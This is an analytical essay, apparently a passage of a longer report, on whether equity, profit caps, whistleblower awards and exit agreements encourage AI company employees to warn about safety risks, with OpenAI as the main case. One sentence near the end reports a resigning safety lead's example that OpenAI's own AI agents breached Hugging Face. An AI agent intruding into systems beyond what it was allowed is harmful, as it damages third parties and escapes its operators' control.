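Dismissal would cost her about twenty times as much as the fall in price would if she kept her job, so even a 5 percent chance of dismissal carries about the same expected loss. Rajgopal also cited fear of job loss to explain why employees stayed silent at Wells Fargo, a bank where 5,300 people took part in a scandal. Employees normally keep their vested shares after dismissal, but OpenAI's exit agreements put even those at risk.

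The price fall can matter more to someone who holds options. If the share price is $100 and her strike price is $90, a 2.8 percent fall reduces her gain from $10 a share to $7.20. On a total gain of $5 million, she would lose $1.4 million. The 2.8 percent is only an average. An allegation that could destroy the company would threaten nearly everything she owns there, and the public most needs to hear the most serious allegations.

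A reward could cover these losses. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, pays people who volunteer original information that leads to a successful case. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives the range as 10 to 30 percent of the sanctions, which must exceed $1 million. If a is the percentage she receives and S the sanctions, an award covers the cost of dismissal when

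aS > $2,884,000

At 30 percent, the sanctions would have to be at least $9.6 million, and at 10 percent at least $28.8 million. If she thought she had only a one-in-five chance of an award, both figures would be five times as high.

Most cases are smaller than that. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports that the SEC brought 348 enforcement actions in the 2026 fiscal year and obtained about $1.1 billion, an average of around $3.2 million per action. An award from a case of that size would be about $320,000 to $950,000. That would more than cover the fall in the value of her shares if she kept her job, but not the cost of losing it.

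She couldn't count on an award either. According to the law firm Phillips & Cohen, the SEC paid just over $60 million to 48 people in fiscal 2025 and received about 27,000 tips. That is about one award for every 560 tips, although cases can take years, so most of the awards must have come from earlier tips. The sums also vary greatly. In fiscal 2024 the SEC paid 47 people more than $255 million, of which two people shared about $98 million. In *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, Smoak (2026) reports that awards more than doubled in the latest fiscal year, but long-term funding for awards depends on sanctions, which have been falling.

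Call and colleagues' data provide little evidence on whether whistleblower awards can outweigh stock options, because the SEC's award program began in August 2011, at the very end of the period they studied.

### Why a safety warning may earn nothing

The SEC's program covers possible violations of federal securities laws, according to the SEC's *Whistleblower Actions During Government Shutdown*. A company can build a dangerous product without breaking those laws. Suppose an engineer believes that a new AI model could help someone make a biological weapon. If her company told investors it ran safety tests that it skipped, she may have evidence of a securities violation. If the company described its tests honestly and decided to accept the risk, there may be no violation, and therefore no sanction or award.

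Timing is also a problem. Accounting fraud leaves false statements that a regulator can punish years later, but a safety warning is most useful before a release, when the company may not yet have broken the law. If the company then fixes the fault, the SEC has nobody to fine and the engineer gets no award, even though she prevented the harm. She would have a better chance of an award if she waited until the company had misled investors about the fault, but by then the warning might be too late.

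An award for safety warnings would therefore need a different trigger, such as a panel's judgment that a warning was serious and made in good faith. That is harder than paying a percentage of a fine, because the panel would have to judge dangers that may never materialize. The award could also attract weak claims from people hoping for money.

### Shares that nobody can sell for years

Equity might encourage a different kind of report, made early and inside the company. Suppose our employee with $5 million in shares finds a fault in a product. Reporting it to her manager would delay the release and lower the share price by 1 percent, costing her $50,000. If she says nothing, there is a 10 percent chance that the fault will cause a scandal within three years and halve the price, so her expected loss is 5 percent, or $250,000. She is therefore better off reporting the fault if she can't sell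 her shares for three years, but better off keeping quiet if she can sell them all next month.

In general, if p is the probability of the scandal, D the proportion by which it would reduce the share price and c the proportion lost by fixing the fault now, an employee who can't sell gains by reporting when

pD > c

The legal scholar Sharon Hannes argues that stock options are an odd way to motivate a junior employee, who can hardly raise the value of a company like Microsoft or Intel by working harder. Options make more sense, Hannes argues, if they encourage employees to monitor one another.

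Some newer evidence supports this. *Keeping them honest?* (Birkhead, 2024) studied large and medium-sized American companies from 2008 to 2019 and found that managers manipulated accounting earnings less where most employees owned shares. Birkhead suggests that employee owners watch each other more closely and that managers share more financial information with them. *Do non-executive employees matter in curbing corporate financial fraud?* (Wu, Cao and Zhang, 2023) compared Chinese companies before and after they adopted employee share plans and found that the plans significantly reduced fraud. The reduction came from share ownership by ordinary employees rather than executives.

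These results seem to contradict those on options, but the arrangements differ. In the plans Birkhead describes, employees usually can't sell until they retire or leave. Their stakes also average about $27,000, compared with roughly $2.2 million for managers. A $27,000 stake gives an employee some reason to care about the company's future but little reason to hide a fraud to protect it. An AI engineer with a $5 million stake is financially closer to the managers. Companies also choose whether to adopt such plans, and those with honest managers may be more willing to share ownership and information with their staff.

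An employee's reason to report a fault early also depends on who would suffer from it. If a dangerous model would mainly harm outsiders and the company would pay little for the damage, D is close to zero and long-held shares give her no financial reason to report. Her manager probably owns shares too, perhaps with an earlier chance to sell them, and may prefer to release the model on time. If he ignores her, she has to either stay silent or go outside the company and risk losing the unvested shares that encouraged her first report.

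## OpenAI's profit cap, 2019 to 2025

OpenAI's profit cap, in force from 2019 to 2025, is the best-known attempt to reduce AI employees' financial incentive to press ahead. Such a cap can make people more cautious only when their stakes approach it, and for most of those six years employees' stakes seem to have been far below it. OpenAI removed the cap at about the time it would have begun to cost people money. The episode is therefore better evidence of how long a voluntary profit cap lasts than of how one affects safety.

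### The 2019 design

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. By 2019 its leaders believed they would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff. OpenAI (2019) announced a new company, OpenAI LP, which could take investors' money while the nonprofit's board kept control. It aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The founders thought AGI might produce far more wealth than the company would need to promise investors, and they wanted most of that wealth to benefit everyone.

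Investors in the first round could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Someone who invested $10 million could take out up to $1 billion, and the nonprofit would get anything above that. OpenAI negotiated a cap with each partner in advance and expected later investors, who took less risk, to accept lower ones. In 2021 Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the cap was by then in single digits, apparently meaning the cap for new investors.

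Every investor and employee signed an agreement that OpenAI's duty to its Charter, a statement of principles, came before their returns, even if they lost their whole stake. The paperwork opened with a warning to this effect in a large purple box. OpenAI also said that, to avoid a dangerous race, it was willing to merge with another organization that shared its values, even if investors then received nothing.

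Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes in the company at one time. When the interests of those with stakes might conflict with the mission, only directors without stakes could vote, including on any decision to pay money out. On paper, this rule kept financial interest out of decisions more completely than the cap did, because a director with no stake gains nothing from a release, however high the cap on investors' returns. But the rule covered only the board, and the engineers who decided how thoroughly to test a model could have stakes. OpenAI advertised "startup-like equity" to recruit them.

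### Profit participation units and the tenfold limit

OpenAI gave employees profit participation units (PPUs). According to Raines, in *OpenAI isn't selling equity*, the units vested in four equal yearly parts, and OpenAI valued new ones at the price investors had paid for employees' units in the most recent tender offer. OpenAI was unprofitable and expected to lose as much as $5 billion in 2024, so a unit was worth only what a buyer would pay for it. If the company never made a profit and buyers lost interest, the unit would be worth nothing.

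The size of the employees' cap is uncertain. The usual figure, ten times a unit's original value, comes from descriptions of OpenAI's job offers that people were discussing online by late 2023. Those descriptions presented it as the limit at the time, not as a permanent rule. OpenAI confirmed in its 2019 announcement that employees had a cap but gave no number, and since it negotiated caps individually, employees may have had different ones. Ten is a reasonable number to use in an example, but few conclusions should depend on it.

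If the tenfold figure is right, employees' units were worth far less than the limit until 2025. *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up* (Victor and Woo) reported that employees sold units in early 2023, when the company was worth about $27 billion. Units granted at that price would have reached ten times their value when OpenAI was worth $270 billion, or rather more, because new investment also raises a company's valuation. Fortune (2024) reported another staff sale at the end of 2024 that valued OpenAI at $157 billion, less than six times its early 2023 valuation. By October 2025 the company was worth $500 billion, more than eighteen times that valuation. Employees who had joined by early 2023 would probably have reached the limit during 2025, the year OpenAI abolished it.

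Units granted in late 2024 would not have reached the profit cap until the company was worth about $1.6 trillion. If each grant had its own starting price, even a long-serving employee who kept receiving new units would always have had some that were far below the cap.

### How a cap changes a gamble

Suppose an employee's stake can pay her at most $10 million. Her company can release a model cautiously, which would make the stake worth $10 million, or it can gamble, with even odds of making it worth $30 million or nothing.

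| | Cautious release | Gamble succeeds | Gamble fails | Gamble on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | $10 million | $30 million | $0 | $15 million |
| Cap of $10 million | $10 million | $10 million | $0 | $5 million |

On average, gambling would gain her $5 million without the cap but lose her $5 million with it. She doesn't have to dislike risk to prefer the cautious release, because the cap, unlike an option, takes away the gains from the gamble and leaves the losses.

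Now suppose she joined more recently, and the cautious release would make her stake worth only $1 million. The same gamble would make it worth $3 million or nothing. The gamble is worth $1.5 million to her on average with or without the cap, because even success would leave her $7 million below the limit. If she cares only about expected money, she will favor the gamble, and the cap will not discourage her.

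The cap's effect therefore depends on how close she is to it. Let S be the value of her stake after the cautious choice, C the cap and p the probability that the gamble succeeds, and suppose failure would leave her with nothing. However large the gain, the gamble can't be worth more than pC to her, so she prefers caution whenever

pC < S

When a gamble has even odds, the cap is certain to make someone with a capped stake cautious only if the stake is worth more than half the limit. When the gamble has a one-in-ten chance of an enormous gain, the stake only has to be worth more than a tenth of the limit. A cap therefore discourages long shots first, which is useful at a company that might be tempted to risk everything on reaching AGI before its rivals. But under a hundredfold cap, a stake would have to grow tenfold before even the one-in-ten gamble lost its appeal.

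Someone far above the limit may become indifferent to risk. Suppose the employee's stake would be worth $40 million without the cap, and a gamble would make it worth either $60 million or $10 million, with even odds. The gamble loses $5 million on average, but the nonprofit bears the whole loss because she receives $10 million either way. She also has good reason to sell her units in the next tender offer, since they can lose value but can't gain any. Once she has sold, she would lose only her job if the company collapsed.

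The cap also gave the nonprofit a convex stake, because it received all returns above the investors' and employees' limits. The body in charge of safety therefore had the most to gain from extreme success. This is less worrying than an executive's stock options because the nonprofit's directors could not keep the money, but a director who hoped to spend a trillion dollars on curing diseases might still favor a strategy with a small chance of enormous returns.

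### A cap that rises by 20 percent a year

In 2023 the press reported that OpenAI had changed its rules to raise the cap by 20 percent a year from 2025. The best evidence for this is a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board, which came out in court three years later. According to GeekWire, the memo projected a return of $92 billion on the $13 billion Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, and a footnote showed a yearly increase of 20 percent starting in 2025. The memo is good evidence about Microsoft's terms, but it doesn't establish that the same increase applied to the first investors or to employees.

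If it did apply to a hundredfold cap, the multiple after t years would be

100 × 1.2^t

which is about 249 after five years and 619 after ten. Someone who had invested $10 million could then take out $6.2 billion instead of $1 billion. The cap would double roughly every four years, and a stake below it that grew by less than 20 percent a year would never catch up. If AGI took decades to pay off, such a cap might never restrict anyone.

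Elon Musk, a co-founder who later sued OpenAI, testified that he had no objection to capped investments in a nonprofit's subsidiary unless the caps were so high that profits were effectively unlimited, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). OpenAI grew so fast that even a hundredfold cap might have limited profits. If the first investors bought in when the company was worth $3 billion, then, again ignoring the effect of new money, they would have reached a fixed hundredfold cap at about $300 billion, which OpenAI was worth in 2025.

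Microsoft's limit was much lower. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes the $92 billion as a goal, but the footnote suggests it was also the cap. It is about seven times what Microsoft had invested, and one increase of 20 percent would have raised it to $110 billion. *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Microsoft received a stake worth about $135 billion when the caps ended in October 2025. The cap and the value of the stake are not fully comparable, because the cap limited payouts and Microsoft negotiated its stake as part of the same deal that ended the caps. Still, the figures suggest that the cap had become a real constraint for OpenAI's largest investor.

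### Why OpenAI dropped the cap

Altman explained the change to employees in a May 2025 letter, published by OpenAI (2025). He wrote that the cap had made sense when it looked as if there might be "one dominant AGI effort" but did not in a world of "many great AGI companies", so OpenAI would move to ordinary stock. He also wrote that making its services available to everyone required hundreds of billions of dollars, and might eventually require trillions. Fortune (2025) quotes him as wanting a "more understandable structure" for a company of OpenAI's size.

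Altman's point about many companies is a better argument for removing the cap if it is about recruitment and fundraising. An engineer or investor who chooses a capped OpenAI over a rival with ordinary shares gives up the chance of a very large gain, and more rivals mean more alternatives. Taken literally, the point is a weak reason to remove a cap, because if competition keeps any one company from making extraordinary profits, a high cap will rarely take anything from investors, and OpenAI could have kept it with little effect.

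The evidence that the structure put investors off is mixed. Obsolete, a publication about the AI industry, obtained a May 2025 letter in which OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general that "many potential investors" in recent rounds had declined to invest because of its unusual governance. Obsolete contrasts this with an earlier report that investors had wanted to buy more of OpenAI than was for sale in October 2024. Both could be true, since demand from the remaining investors could still have exceeded what was for sale. In 2024, Raines also found investors eager to buy capped units at a valuation above $100 billion.

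The lawyers' complaint was about governance in general, so it doesn't help separate the effect of the cap from that of nonprofit control. SoftBank's reaction is a little more informative. It had invested $30 billion, with the right to take back $10 billion if OpenAI did not restructure. When OpenAI announced in May that the nonprofit would stay in control but the caps would be removed, SoftBank's finance chief said that nothing had really changed. SoftBank may have cared more about its returns than about who was formally in charge, although critics thought the new plan also weakened the nonprofit's control.

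### The recapitalization of October 2025

OpenAI completed the change on October 28, 2025, when its operating company became a public benefit corporation, whose directors have to consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the company, Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. At a total value of $500 billion, the Foundation's share was worth $130 billion and the employees and other investors' combined share was worth $235 billion.

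Everyone now has the same kind of stock, with no limit on its return. In May, *What OpenAI's Governance Reversal Means*, by Palazzolo, Mascarenhas and Efrati, had described a plan to exchange employees' profit-sharing units for traditional stock, and the restructuring carried it out. The Foundation also has a warrant that will give it more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* notes that OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the Foundation would receive.

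The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them, and its safety committee can halt a release. Under an agreement with Delaware's attorney general, the company's directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety questions. The 2019 rule instead excluded directors with financial stakes from votes where money and mission might conflict. The earlier rule was easier to enforce because an outsider can check whether a director owns a stake, but not what she considered when voting.

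Defenders of the deal point to how much the nonprofit now owns. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, called it one of the best-resourced philanthropic organizations ever and announced that it would first spend $25 billion on health and on making society more resilient to AI. The nonprofit's stake also gains value as the company grows, and was worth about $200 billion by May 2026. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, similarly argued in court that the nonprofit benefits when the company becomes more valuable, according to Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment*. But GeekWire reports that Nadella did not know of any full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026, or of any grants it had made.

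Before the deal, a coalition of critics asked the attorneys general to stop an earlier version of the plan. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes an early proposal from the founders to structure the project so that the technology "belongs to the world via some sort of nonprofit". After the deal, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit had given up hundreds of billions of dollars for nothing. He cites an estimate by the columnist Matt Levine that the old caps would have let investors and employees take about $272 billion. The nonprofit would have received everything above that.

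Levine's figure allows a rough comparison. If V is the total value OpenAI eventually produces for its owners, in billions of dollars, the nonprofit would have done better under the caps when

V − 272 > 0.26V

or when V is more than about $368 billion. At $500 billion, it would have received $228 billion under the caps, compared with $130 billion now. At $1 trillion it would have received $728 billion, compared with $260 billion. Mowshowitz puts the loss at more than $250 billion, and thinks a plausible case exists for more than $500 billion.

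The comparison depends heavily on the details of the caps. Mowshowitz thinks Levine's estimate was too low even at the time, and OpenAI has raised a great deal of money since. If all the caps had risen by 20 percent a year from 2025, the $272 billion would have become about $1.7 trillion by 2035, and the nonprofit would then have been better off under the caps only if V exceeded about $2.3 trillion. The old arrangement was worth the most to the nonprofit if OpenAI made enormous profits soon, which is also the outcome the founders had designed the cap for.

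Mowshowitz also rejects the argument that OpenAI had to remove the caps to raise money. Even if new investors insisted on uncapped shares, he argues, the company could have sold them such shares and kept the caps on existing investments. He doubts that existing investors would have demanded refunds when their stakes had more than doubled in value. His argument is fairly convincing for investors, who had accepted the caps and could not easily withdraw their money, but less so for employees. An engineer with capped units could have left for a rival, or resented working next to a new colleague with uncapped shares.

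He is happier with the terms on control. He considers the nonprofit's powers over safety more important than its share of the profits, provided those powers last and people use them well. He also notes that OpenAI retained its commitment to join forces with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to AGI. But he expects the pressure on the nonprofit to continue, since its share of the profits has already proved negotiable.

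### Brockman's journal and Musk's lawsuit

In 2024, Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and another co-founder, accusing them of betraying the nonprofit's mission in order to enrich themselves. The trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026 made public unusually direct evidence of what the founders wanted. In September 2017, while they were arguing about whether to create a for-profit company, Brockman wrote in his journal, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he also wrote that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" the economics, and later that it "would be nice to be making the billions".

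AP's *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026) reported Brockman's testimony that his stake was worth almost $30 billion and that he had invested none of his own money. Musk's lawyer asked him why he had not given $29 billion of it to the nonprofit. According to Miami Herald's *Musk's lawyer pushes OpenAI's Brockman to give back $29 billion*, Brockman explained the journal entry by saying that he had been deciding between accepting Musk's terms and starting a company without him, and that with a billion dollars he would have felt "good" about either.

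The journal also contains evidence for a kinder view. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) published longer extracts, in which Brockman ranked a well-funded nonprofit as his second choice, after a for-profit company with suitable controls, and wrote that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk. Each side chose extracts that helped its case. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), the judge ruled in a January 2026 order that one interpretation of the notes would support a claim of fraud, though others may be innocuous.

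The court never decided between these interpretations. In May 2026 an advisory jury found after two hours that Musk had sued too late. The judge agreed and dismissed the case without ruling on whether OpenAI had broken its promises (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The next month OpenAI filed confidential papers for a possible stock market listing, which the 2025 reorganization had enabled, according to *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026).

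Brockman's journal shows that he was thinking about money and worried about honesty. He wrote it more than a year before the cap existed and eight years before OpenAI removed it, so it does little to explain either decision. The size of his stake is more useful for judging the cap's design. A cap set as a multiple of money invested doesn't work for someone who invested nothing, because any multiple of zero is zero. His cap must have depended on something else, perhaps the value of his stake when he received it, and a founder's stake may start out very large. A limit in dollars would have been simpler. If OpenAI had limited every individual to $1 billion, the figure in Brockman's journal, about $29 billion of his present stake would belong to the nonprofit.

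### Hiring, risk and releases under the cap

The cap did not stop OpenAI from hiring. The company had around 100 employees when it announced the cap and was worth $500 billion when it dropped it. *Our structure* says the new arrangement will help to "attract and retain the talent" OpenAI needs, which implies that the old one was a disadvantage, but it gives no figures on rejected offers or resignations. The disadvantage was probably small at first. The salary cap at Ben & Jerry's reduced an executive's pay from the first day, whereas a new OpenAI employee with $1 million in units could still hope for $10 million. The disadvantage may have grown in 2025, when some employees were reaching the limit and rivals were offering very large pay packages.

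The clearest evidence about employees' financial motives comes from November 2023, when the nonprofit's board fired Altman during a tender offer for OpenAI shares. About 90 percent of the staff signed a letter backing his threat to re-create OpenAI at Microsoft, and the board took him back. A former employee who signed the letter told Obsolete that "people had millions of dollars on the line" and that colleagues had talked a lot about how the crisis would affect the share sale. OpenAI's lawyers denied that money explained the support for Altman and said there was no evidence that it did.

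One anonymous account is not enough to establish why hundreds of people signed. The same former employee said that many of them thought the company would die otherwise, which would have alarmed them even if they had no stake in it. But if they did have a financial motive, the cap would have done little to weaken it. Investors were then discussing a valuation of about $90 billion, a little over three times the figure from early 2023, so units granted at the earlier price would have been only a third of the way to a tenfold limit. The rule that kept directors' financial interests out of their votes would not have weakened this motive either, because the staff who threatened to leave had stakes of their own.

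No public evidence shows that the cap led OpenAI to delay, change or cancel a release. The trial did not cover this question. When lawyers argued over how much an expert on AI risk could say, the judge told them it was "not a trial on the safety of AI". The cap may still have had some effect, since an engineer who felt slightly freer to recommend another month of testing would leave no public trace. But most employees' units were too far below the limit for a large effect to be likely before 2025.

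OpenAI could use its own records to investigate whether the cap made employees more cautious. It knows what each employee was granted and when, and presumably who raised objections before each release. If the cap had this effect, employees with units from early 2023 or before should have become more willing to recommend a delay as they neared the limit in 2025, compared with colleagues who joined later. That difference should have shrunk after October, when OpenAI removed the cap and a successful launch could again raise the value of the older units.

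## OpenAI's exit agreements: vested equity and the freedom to criticise

Until May 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to promise never to criticize the company or risk losing their vested profit participation units, which could be worth millions of dollars. OpenAI withdrew the threat within a week of the first press report about it, and former employees have since criticized the company openly. Current employees have gained much less, because dismissal can still cost them their jobs and unvested shares, and the law protects only some kinds of warning.

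### What leavers had to sign

Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed the terms of OpenAI's exit agreements in two reports in May 2024. Under the company's termination papers, departing employees had to sign a "release of claims" within 60 days to keep their vested units. A release of claims is normally a promise not to sue. Piper wrote, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison reproduces, that this one also barred former employees from criticizing OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or later broke the terms could lose all their vested equity.

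Because of the secrecy clause, outsiders could not tell whether a former employee who said nothing had no complaints or had signed the agreement. The clause also made it hard for current employees to find out what they would face when they left.

OpenAI also gave former employees little time to make a decision that could cost them millions of dollars. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the termination documents expired after seven days, and the company resisted when former employees asked for more time to consult a lawyer.

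A court might have refused to enforce the promise of silence. A contract usually requires each side to give the other something, and OpenAI offered only units that the employee already owned. But a leaver would have had to risk the units to find out. If V is the value of her units, q the chance that she would lose them by refusing and F the amount she would pay to be free to criticize the company, she signs when

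qV > F

If a departing employee held $2 million in units and had a 20 percent chance of losing them by refusing to sign, she would refuse only if her freedom to speak were worth more than $400,000 to her. OpenAI's valuation more than tripled during 2023, which raised the expected loss from refusing, so by the end of the year the same clause would have silenced more people.

At least one employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign the exit agreement. He had joined OpenAI in 2022 and worked on the governance of advanced AI, and he quit in April 2024. He said he expected to lose equity that made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. Few people would give up so much for the right to criticize a former employer.

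### Who could sell

The documents also let OpenAI decide who could take part in tender offers, which were usually the only way employees could turn units into cash. CNBC reported in June 2024 that in at least two offers former employees could sell no more than $2 million of units, while current employees could sell up to $10 million.

Shutting someone out of a sale takes nothing back from her, but it can still be very costly. Suppose a former employee has $200,000 in savings and units that she could sell for $3 million in this year's tender offer. If OpenAI excludes her, she has to keep the units, which in a few years will be worth either $6 million or nothing, with equal odds. On average she loses nothing by waiting. But if she judges outcomes by proportional changes in her wealth, like the risk-averse option holder in the earlier example, she values the wait the same as a guaranteed sum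 of

√(6.2 million × 0.2 million) ≈ $1.11 million

Selling now would leave her with $3.2 million. Exclusion therefore costs her about $2.1 million, although OpenAI has not canceled a single unit.

This power may also silence people more broadly than a written ban on criticism, which at least defines what they may not say. Someone who hopes for an invitation to the next tender offer has to guess which remarks might annoy the company, and a cautious person will probably avoid even mild ones. She would also struggle to prove that OpenAI had excluded her because of something she said, and she would face the same worry with every offer.

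Later in June 2024, CNBC reported that OpenAI had promised current and former employees equal access to tender offers, with the same limit on sales. A stock market listing would remove most of OpenAI's remaining power over share sales, because shareholders can sell on an exchange without the company's permission, usually after an initial waiting period.

### Altman's apology and the signed documents

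Sam Altman replied soon after Piper's first report. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, a blog post, presents his statement alongside Piper's findings. Altman wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He conceded that the exit papers had contained a provision about canceling equity and said it should never have been there. He called it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running OpenAI and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

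His claim that OpenAI never took back vested equity may well be true, since nobody has publicly identified a case. But that is little evidence of whether the threat worked, because the company would never have to cancel any equity if everyone signed and kept quiet.

Altman's claim not to have known is harder to accept. Vox obtained documents bearing his signature for the company that held employees' equity, and they gave OpenAI wide powers over that equity. His signature does not prove that he knew, since a chief executive can sign long legal documents without reading every clause. But the separation letter stated the 60-day condition in one plain sentence, and it was signed by Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, the vice president who ran personnel. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement.

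OpenAI then told former employees in a memo that it had not canceled their vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It also promised not to enforce the ban on criticism, except where the company had likewise agreed not to criticise the employee. This gave most former employees what they needed, but they had to rely on a promise from the company that had written the original terms, and OpenAI did not promise them access to tender offers.

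### The Right to Warn letter and the complaint to the SEC

On June 4, 2024, thirteen people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter asking AI companies to let staff speak about risks. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo, and two had worked at Google DeepMind. The letter argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because they focus on illegal conduct and many of the dangers of AI were not yet illegal.

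The signers asked companies for four commitments. A company should not ban criticism about risks, or punish critics by interfering with their vested economic benefits. It should give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization. It should support open criticism as long as people protect trade secrets. And it should not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks if those channels fail.

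The phrase about vested benefits was broad enough to cover both cancelling units and excluding someone from a tender offer. Six of the eleven signers from OpenAI stayed anonymous, including all four who still worked there. OpenAI had by then promised to leave vested equity alone, so these four were probably more afraid of consequences at work than of losing their equity.

In July, The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements. According to the complaint, the agreements required employees to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities and waive their right to whistleblower awards. SEC rules prohibit companies from impeding people who want to contact the agency, including through confidentiality agreements. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures.

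The waiver could have mattered a great deal, because an SEC award is one of the few payments that could make up for losing a job and a large block of unvested shares. But the complaint is an allegation, and it does not establish that the agreements kept anyone from going to the SEC.

### Company policy and the law in late 2026

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. Employees can report a problem to a manager, the personnel or legal department, or an anonymous hotline, and the policy prohibits retaliation against those who report in good faith. Publishing it was useful because employees can hold the company to it and outsiders can check whether the company follows it. But OpenAI can rewrite the policy, and employees who distrust its leaders have little reason to trust an investigation those leaders control.

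California's SB 53, a law on the safety of the most powerful AI models, took effect in January 2026. It prohibits contracts that stop certain employees from reporting catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's old ban on criticism would now be illegal to the extent that it blocked such a report.

The law covers only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer who discovers a danger outside her own job may therefore have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects her only if she suspects that the company has broken a law or regulation. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticized late amendments that narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards.

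The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect more people, including former employees and contractors. It would apply when a company fails to respond to a serious danger, even if the company has broken no law. Employees who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and receive double back pay.

European Union rules go further in some respects. The whistleblower directive of 2019 protects workers, contractors, former staff and shareholders, and since August 2, 2026, it has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. It protects some disclosures to the public, for instance when the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. If a whistleblower suffers harm after a report, the employer has to prove that it had other grounds for its actions. However, an engineer working for an American company in San Francisco probably can't rely on these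 rules.

| | Who is covered | Where they can report | What they can report | Loss of equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Employees who work on serious safety risks | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues with power to investigate | Catastrophic danger, or breaches of SB 53 | Not mentioned; bans retaliation in general |
| Federal bill (proposed) | Current and former employees, contractors | Regulators, Congress, managers | Serious danger, breaches of federal law, security lapses that could let others steal AI technology | Not mentioned; bans discrimination in the terms of employment |
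| EU rules (in force) | Workers, contractors, former staff, shareholders | The company, the authorities and sometimes the public | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU laws | Not mentioned by name; financial loss counts as retaliation |

Canceling vested shares to punish a protected report would very probably count as retaliation under all three. If a company fires someone illegally, a court could also compensate her for the unvested shares she forfeited, though the two sides would probably argue about what they would have been worth. Exclusion from a tender offer is less certain. SB 53 protects employees, and a former employee who isn't invited to sell might struggle to show that the law covers her or that the company owed her an invitation. The EU's wording seems to fit her case best.

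These laws protect the whistleblower's position but do not pay her for the risk. SB 53 would protect the engineer in the earlier biological weapon example if such risks were part of her job and she reported the danger to the attorney general. But even if she won a lawsuit, she might go years without her salary or shares.

### Departures after 2024

Many safety staff left during 2024. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained by August. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team on controlling future AI systems, wrote when he resigned in May that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Futurism reported that Rosie Campbell, another safety researcher, left after three and a half years and said in her published farewell message that changes over the previous year had unsettled her.

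Former staff continued to criticise OpenAI in 2026. In February Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, resigned over advertising in ChatGPT and explained why in The New York Times. According to Tech Brew (2026), Hitzig feared that the company's business would create "strong incentives to override its own rules". Under the old exit agreement, a former employee who published such an article could have lost all their vested equity.

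These cases suggest that withdrawing the threat made a difference, but they don't show how much. Nobody can count the people who would have spoken before May 2024 without the agreement, because it concealed how many people it silenced. OpenAI also employs far more people than it did then, so more public criticism would be likely even if former employees were no more willing to speak. Public concern about AI has grown too, which gives them a larger audience.

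### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson's resignation in October 2026 is a particularly useful case because he had worked on OpenAI's safety procedures. He had led transparency work on the safety team and the drafting of the company's current Preparedness Framework, its main policy on dangerous capabilities. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) also credits him with the safety reports for twelve launches.

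Robinson explained his decision in an essay in The Atlantic on October 3. He called OpenAI's culture "broken", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He wrote that the company had thrived by trial and error, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. He argued that this method guarantees occasional failures, which grow as AI systems become more capable. In one of his examples, OpenAI's own AI agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

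He described his colleagues as smart, hardworking people who try to make good choices. But he wrote that as OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next", it fails to take the care he thinks necessary (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup and slow planning so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster.

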